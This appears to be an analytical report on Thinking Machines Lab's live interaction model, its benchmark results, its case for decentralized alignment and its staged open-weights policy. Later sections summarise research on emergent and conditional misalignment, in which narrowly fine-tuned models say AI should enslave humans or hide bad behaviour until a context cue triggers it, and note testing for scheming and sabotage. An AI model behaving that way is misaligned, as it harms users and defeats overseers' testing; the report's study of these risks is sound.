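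### An interruption, slice by slice

Suppose an adjuster has two photographs of a stained ceiling on a screen, and the interaction model receives the screen as video. While the model is explaining aloud why the stain on the left looks old, the adjuster says "No, this one" and points to the photograph on the right.

A conventional voice assistant would stop talking, wait for a pause, and send its language model the words "no, this one". The words alone don't identify a photograph. The interaction model is meant to handle the moment like this:

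1. During the first slice, the beginning of "no" and the first movement of the adjuster's hand come in while the model is still producing the next 200 milliseconds of its explanation.
2. The model then has both in its sequence. It can generate silence in the next slice or the one after.
3. Over the next few slices, the words "this one" arrive together with images of a finger resting on the right-hand photograph. They sit side by side in the sequence, so the model can use the gesture to work out what the words refer to.
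4. The model starts to describe the right-hand stain. To find out whether the damage is older than the policy, it hands the conversation to the background model, which looks up the paperwork.
5. The adjuster asks something else and gets an answer. When the background model reports that the photograph predates the policy, the interaction model waits for a suitable moment and mentions it.

The first three steps would take about a second. The hard part is telling an interruption from other speech. If the adjuster had murmured "uh-huh" or spoken to a colleague at the next desk, the model should have carried on.

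### What the lab tested

FD-bench v1.5 tests this by playing recorded audio to a model and scoring how it responds. In the recordings, the user interrupts, makes small sounds of agreement, or talks to somebody else, or other people talk in the background. The table gives the FD-bench result and others that Thinking Machines Lab published in May 2026. Some rival models can either answer at once or reason first, so the table gives the best rival score in each mode.

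| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival, instant | Best rival, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, FD-bench v1 (seconds, lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Interruptions and other voices, FD-bench v1.5 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Spoken tasks that need tools, FD-bench v3 (%) | 68.0, with background model | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about live video, QIVD (%) | 54.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
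| Long spoken conversations, Audio MultiChallenge (%) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| Reasoning about spoken questions, BigBench Audio (%) | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with background model | 81.4 | 96.6 |

The 23.5-point lead on FD-bench v1.5 is the best evidence for building the timing into the model. The lead in speed is less impressive, because the fastest rival, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, replied in 0.57 seconds and was only 0.17 seconds behind, less than the length of one slice. The slowest rival took 2.14 seconds.

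The system's score on BigBench Audio depends heavily on its background model. On its own, the interaction model scored below OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5. Adding the background model raised the score by about 21 points, level with the best reasoning systems, but the lab did not report how long users would wait for those answers.

The lab's model did poorly on QIVD, a video test on which five of the six rival setups scored higher. In each short clip, a person does something and asks a question about it, much as the adjuster does when pointing at the photograph.

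The lab also tested whether a model can speak up without a spoken cue, which ordinary voice systems aren't built to do. It wrote two of the tests itself. In one, the model must speak at set times, such as giving a reminder to breathe every four seconds. In the other, it must respond while the user is still talking. The lab adapted three more tests from existing video collections. In one of these, the model has to count someone's exercise repetitions aloud, and its last number must be within one of the true count. In another, it says "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends. Its score is the time its interval shares with the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. If the action ran from second 10 to second 20 and the model marked 12 to 22, it would score 8/12, or 0.67.

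According to the lab, no existing model could meaningfully do any of the five tasks, and rival models stayed silent or answered wrongly. This shows a difference in kind, since a system that responds only when it hears speech cannot count push-ups. But the lab chose the tasks to show what its design makes possible.

All these comparisons date from May 2026, and the lab chose both the tests and the competitors. The tests measure conversation. None of them measured whether people do the same job better with an interaction model than with an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show that an adjuster who can interrupt makes better decisions.

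Eight days after the preview, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outsiders several grants of $100,000, plus $25,000 in credit for Tinker. The lab wanted independent tests of live interaction, and ways for people to follow and steer an agent during a long task. The second request addresses the problem that the lab's argument starts from. A user can interrupt the interaction model mid-sentence, but how to redirect a model that is hours into a task is still a research question. The lab also said it had only "scratched the surface" of how its own two models could work together.

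### What people can use now

The lab listed several limits of the preview. Continuous sound and video pile up quickly (an hour of conversation contains 18,000 slices), so very long sessions need careful management of what the model keeps. A poor internet connection makes the experience much worse. The lab's larger models were too slow to answer in real time, so it built the preview on a model with 276 billion weights, the same number as Inkling-Small.

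Live speech also makes safety harder, because a model may have to respond to a dangerous request before the user has finished making it. The lab trained the model to refuse in natural spoken language and to keep refusing over long conversations. It refused 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, but those requests were written rather than spoken.

The lab planned a limited preview within months and a wider release, including larger models, later in 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that only selected partners would have access during the preview. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* predicted that the interaction model would be the company's first public model, but Inkling came out first. In November the "Interaction" link on the lab's website still led to the May announcement, and by early December no report of a public release had appeared.

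The models that customers can use all work in turns and accept fewer kinds of input than TML-Interaction-Small, which takes text, sound and video and produces text and speech. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Its pretraining material included video, but the lab doesn't list video among the inputs it reasons over. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, takes text and images. Customers therefore can't yet get a model that they can both train on their own work and talk to while it is answering. An insurer that wanted to train a model on recorded phone calls would have to use Inkling, which is older and weaker, or train Inkling 2 Small on transcripts instead.

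## How does the plan differ from that of labs racing to AGI?

Emily Chang of Bloomberg, interviewing Mira Murati on 4 June 2026, described Thinking Machines Lab as "basically trying to build an AGI lab from scratch". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Chang pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had a long head start. Murati didn't dispute the description. In the transcript, CEOInterviews' *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she described one path to stronger AI that is "very autonomous" and doesn't depend much on people's daily experience. She said this path was fast and that autonomy was a very important part of progress, but she thought the field had neglected human intent and bringing machine intelligence "closer to where the knowledge is".

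As an example, she said that multiplying in Roman numerals is miserable but a child can do it quickly in modern numerals, and that the better notation opened up a whole area of mathematics. She wants AI to be a tool for thought in the same way, by changing what people are able to think about.

Chang also asked whether people would ever stop being needed in the loop. CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety* quotes Murati's reply that the more durable path is to keep them there "for as long as we can". Her answer allows for the possibility that people will eventually be out of the loop. The lab's mission essay, published five weeks later, is firmer and says that what machines should think about "must remain with us".

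Murati was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, after its board fired Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reported that, when asked about trust in AI's leaders, she was less worried about any one leader's character than about the lack of structural checks, since well-intentioned people also make bad decisions. She wanted people to have the tools and information to judge for themselves what AI was good for, instead of relying on an authority's approval. Much of the essay is an attempt to turn that preference into a technical program.

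### Knowledge that people can't write down

Thinking Machines Lab draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it. The lab also draws on Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued that people know more than they can tell. From these ideas, the lab reasons that a chef's or a shopkeeper's know-how is local, changes constantly and is hard for outsiders to read, so a central intelligence that tries to collect it will get only a snapshot. The lab concludes that AI has to be as dispersed as the knowledge, and that people have to keep shaping the AI as they work.

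The lab also cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said that people must have the knowledge and skill to teach a machine in order to master it. The lab takes this as evidence that human knowledge and machine intelligence strengthen each other. But the example could also mean, less comfortably, that the craftsmen matter only until the machine has learned what they know.

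Scientific research is a harder case for the lab than chess and mathematics, which the lab exempts. Good researchers develop research taste, a sense of which experiment to run next, but can seldom explain it fully. This makes it a good example of Polanyi's unwritten knowledge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this taste on eight AI research problems. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, kept the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

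Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked under the same limits and used the same coding agent. The best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model is twice as efficient.

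Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

So a model that one company trained for everybody beat specialists at a kind of judgment they had acquired over years of practice. This is a problem for the lab's argument, because it means know-how can be within a general model's reach even when nobody can write it down.

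The lab could answer that the eight problems resemble chess more than a restaurant, because each came with a clear score and the model had access to the data it needed. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by withholding it on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't. The study also didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

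In the transcripts, the best experts were still better than the models at accounting for random variation in results. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither group was more original, at least on these problems. In a sample of 540 final submissions from models, none contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

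Hayek's part of the argument holds up better than Polanyi's. A shopkeeper knows that the school across the road closes early this Friday, which a model can't learn from general training. But someone can simply give the model that fact or connect it to the shop's calendar. Hayek was arguing against a single planner who decides for everyone. A thousand shops can run copies of the same model, each using its own shop's records and controlled by that shop's owner, and decisions will be as dispersed as before. To show that knowledge has to go into the weights, the lab needs cases where it is both local and hard to put into words, such as an adjuster's ability to recognize an old water stain. Such cases surely exist, but the essay gives no way to estimate how much of a business's knowledge is like that.

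### What the lab gains when its customers differ

The lab also argues that a company offering one model to every customer profits by absorbing what makes each customer distinct. If the skill of an insurer's adjusters ends up in a general model, every competing insurer can rent that skill. A company that sells customization does better when the insurer has something of its own worth training a model on.

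Some buyers may well prefer control to raw ability. IBM reported that Aaron Baughman, one of its research fellows, said of Inkling that greater control could be more useful to some businesses than a model that wins a leaderboard.

But the lab charges for training and running models, and it earns the same from ten insurers with nearly identical claims models as from ten with very different ones. According to the essay, customers are best off owning their AI instead of renting it. Yet a customer who downloads an open model and runs it in-house stops paying the lab, so the lab has a financial reason to keep customers on its own computers, whatever its mission. The lab's promise never to train on what customers upload probably protects the insurer more than the lab's financial incentives do, but any competitor could make the same promise.

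### Whose values go into the weights

The essay's most ambitious proposal is what the lab calls decentralized alignment, in which many models would carry the values of their different owners. The lab argues that each company now uses its current flagship model to generate training data and rewards for the next one, so each generation takes on the habits of the last, and everyone who uses the product gets the same character. However well a company runs this process, whoever gained control of it would control the values of an AI that many people depend on.

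The lab sees a larger danger if AI comes to do most valuable work with little human input. It argues, drawing on *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 work by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on what people produce. An institution that no longer needed people's work would have less reason to care what people wanted. The lab's remedy is to have many AIs, developed in different places, that disagree, compete and learn from each other.

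The lab also has a safety reason for putting an owner's values in the weights. If users could change a central model's core behavior with prompts, an attacker could change it too by trying one prompt after another. The maker therefore has to prevent prompts from changing the model's core values, so anyone who wants different values has to train them in.

The lab's own practice complicates this because, as Axios noted, some of Inkling's training data came from other companies' open models. By the essay's logic, Inkling will have picked up some of those models' habits. A customer who trains a small add-on to Inkling gets those habits too, along with whatever Thinking Machines Lab put there. Customized models built on the same base may therefore be less diverse than they look.

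The plan also leaves a gap between a model's owner and its users. The lab objects that a model shaped in one place encodes "the values of its owner, not the individual users it serves". That would be just as true of an insurer's claims model. If the insurer trains it to be suspicious, a family claiming for a flooded house has to deal with a suspicious model and has no say in how it was trained. Moving control from a few AI companies to thousands of businesses makes it harder for anyone to take control of all the models at once, but it does little for people who only use models that someone else controls.

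### When narrow training changes everything else

Some owners will want a model to do harm, and others will cause it by accident, because training a model for one narrow task can change how it behaves in general.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, using 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When asked about other topics, the models sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time after this training, and never before it. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

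Bad code alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. One plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give someone flawed code without warning them, and then acts like that assistant in general.

A business is more likely to have poor advice in its files than sabotaged code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the experiment to health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other fields, using 6,000 questions in each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. However, every answer in these training sets was wrong,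 while most of the decisions in an insurer's closed claims would be sound.

Mixing in good examples may only make the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the bad behavior until something in the context brings it back. With GPT-4o, questions formatted as a code template drew the most misaligned answers, while a note mentioning a Python programmer had a weaker effect. A company that tested its new model on ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem until the model did the kind of work the company had trained it to do.

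These findings partly support the lab, which maintains that training changes habits that a prompt does not. Training on a few thousand flawed programs changed a model's attitude toward humanity. But the findings also mean that anyone who customizes a model takes on some of the safety work of an AI company. A large insurer could perhaps afford to test properly for such side effects, but most of the shops and restaurants in the lab's essay could not.

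### Opening the weights in stages

In the essay, the lab concedes that people who can shape a model deeply can also make it harmful, and promises research into making models safer without taking away ownership. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published three weeks later, discusses this risk more fully, using hacking as its example. In April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines Lab says it is uncertain whether society would be safer if everyone had such a model, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

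Before releasing Inkling as an open model, Thinking Machines ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and for harmful requests, some of them in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. It also fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. OpenAI had taken the same approach a year earlier. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes training the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing it with other models.

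Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or self-harm.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

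The lab concluded that releasing Inkling openly was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible standard for a single release, because withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is free to download. It is weaker as a rule for a whole industry. If every company compares its model with the last one released, each can add a little risk, and the total can keep growing without anyone having to decide whether it is acceptable. The lab says that finding no added capability is not enough, and that it also considered whether being able to customize Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

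The standard will also become harder to meet. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models reduce market concentration, which is one of Thinking Machines' aims, but warns that harmful abilities can spread through them quickly and irreversibly.

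The lab wants to study one possible technical solution, which is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for this approach. The researchers removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. However, filtering wouldn't stop someone from giving the model the missing papers to read. It also suits biology better than hacking, which relies on the ordinary programming skills that the lab is working hard to improve.

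The lab also plans to widen access gradually. Customers first use a model through a service that the lab monitors, or fine-tune it on the lab's computers, while security teams prepare. The lab opens the weights when the evidence supports it. Inkling 2 Small began this way, with closed weights. The lab planned to open them the following week, but Artificial Analysis listed the date as unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the lab did so. The lab has opened the weights of the much smaller Inkling 2 Mini.

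Each closed stage makes alignment less decentralized. While the lab holds the weights, it can cut off a customer whose use of the model it considers harmful, which makes it the kind of central authority its essay warns about. Keeping the weights closed may well be the right choice for a dangerous model, but the more capable the lab's models become, the longer it will have reason to keep deciding what users may do with them.

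### What the lab trains for and what its rivals sell

The companies the lab contrasts itself with offer many of the same things. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, and has released open weights and live voice models. Google also has a live voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Support for open weights is also common. Astral Codex Ten lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Meta among more than a hundred signatories of an open letter in favor of them. Anthropic was the most notable company not to sign, but said it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities.

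Thinking Machines Lab differs mainly in the role it gives these products. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and sells customization alongside them. Thinking Machines Lab lets customers train its strongest text model and has said it will give away the weights. This is a real commercial difference, but it doesn't require a different kind of training, and several Chinese developers of open models also differ from OpenAI in this way.

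The training looks much like other labs'. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Inkling 2 Small improved most over Inkling-Small on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Its score on one such test, AutomationBench-AA, was 46%, up from 5%. On long office assignments, it met 50% of the graders' criteria, up from 20%. It answered 34% of factual questions correctly, up only slightly from 32%.

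When Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small, it put programming and automated research first. It reported, for example, that in ten-hour runs the model solved an average of about 54 of 69 problems that involved speeding up programs for graphics processors, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such work speeds up AI development, so any company racing to AGI would want its models to be good at it. The launch post has a section on customizability but none on live collaboration.

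This is consistent with the essay, in which the lab says that human judgment needs models that compete at the frontier and that machines should do whatever they can do reliably alone. A customer also gets more from training a strong base than a weak one. But the lab's two aims can conflict. Inkling 2 Small generates about 150,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' index, four times as many as Inkling-Small. That may be worthwhile when nobody is waiting, but an adjuster who wants to work alongside the model would probably face more of the long waits that the lab complains about in its essay.
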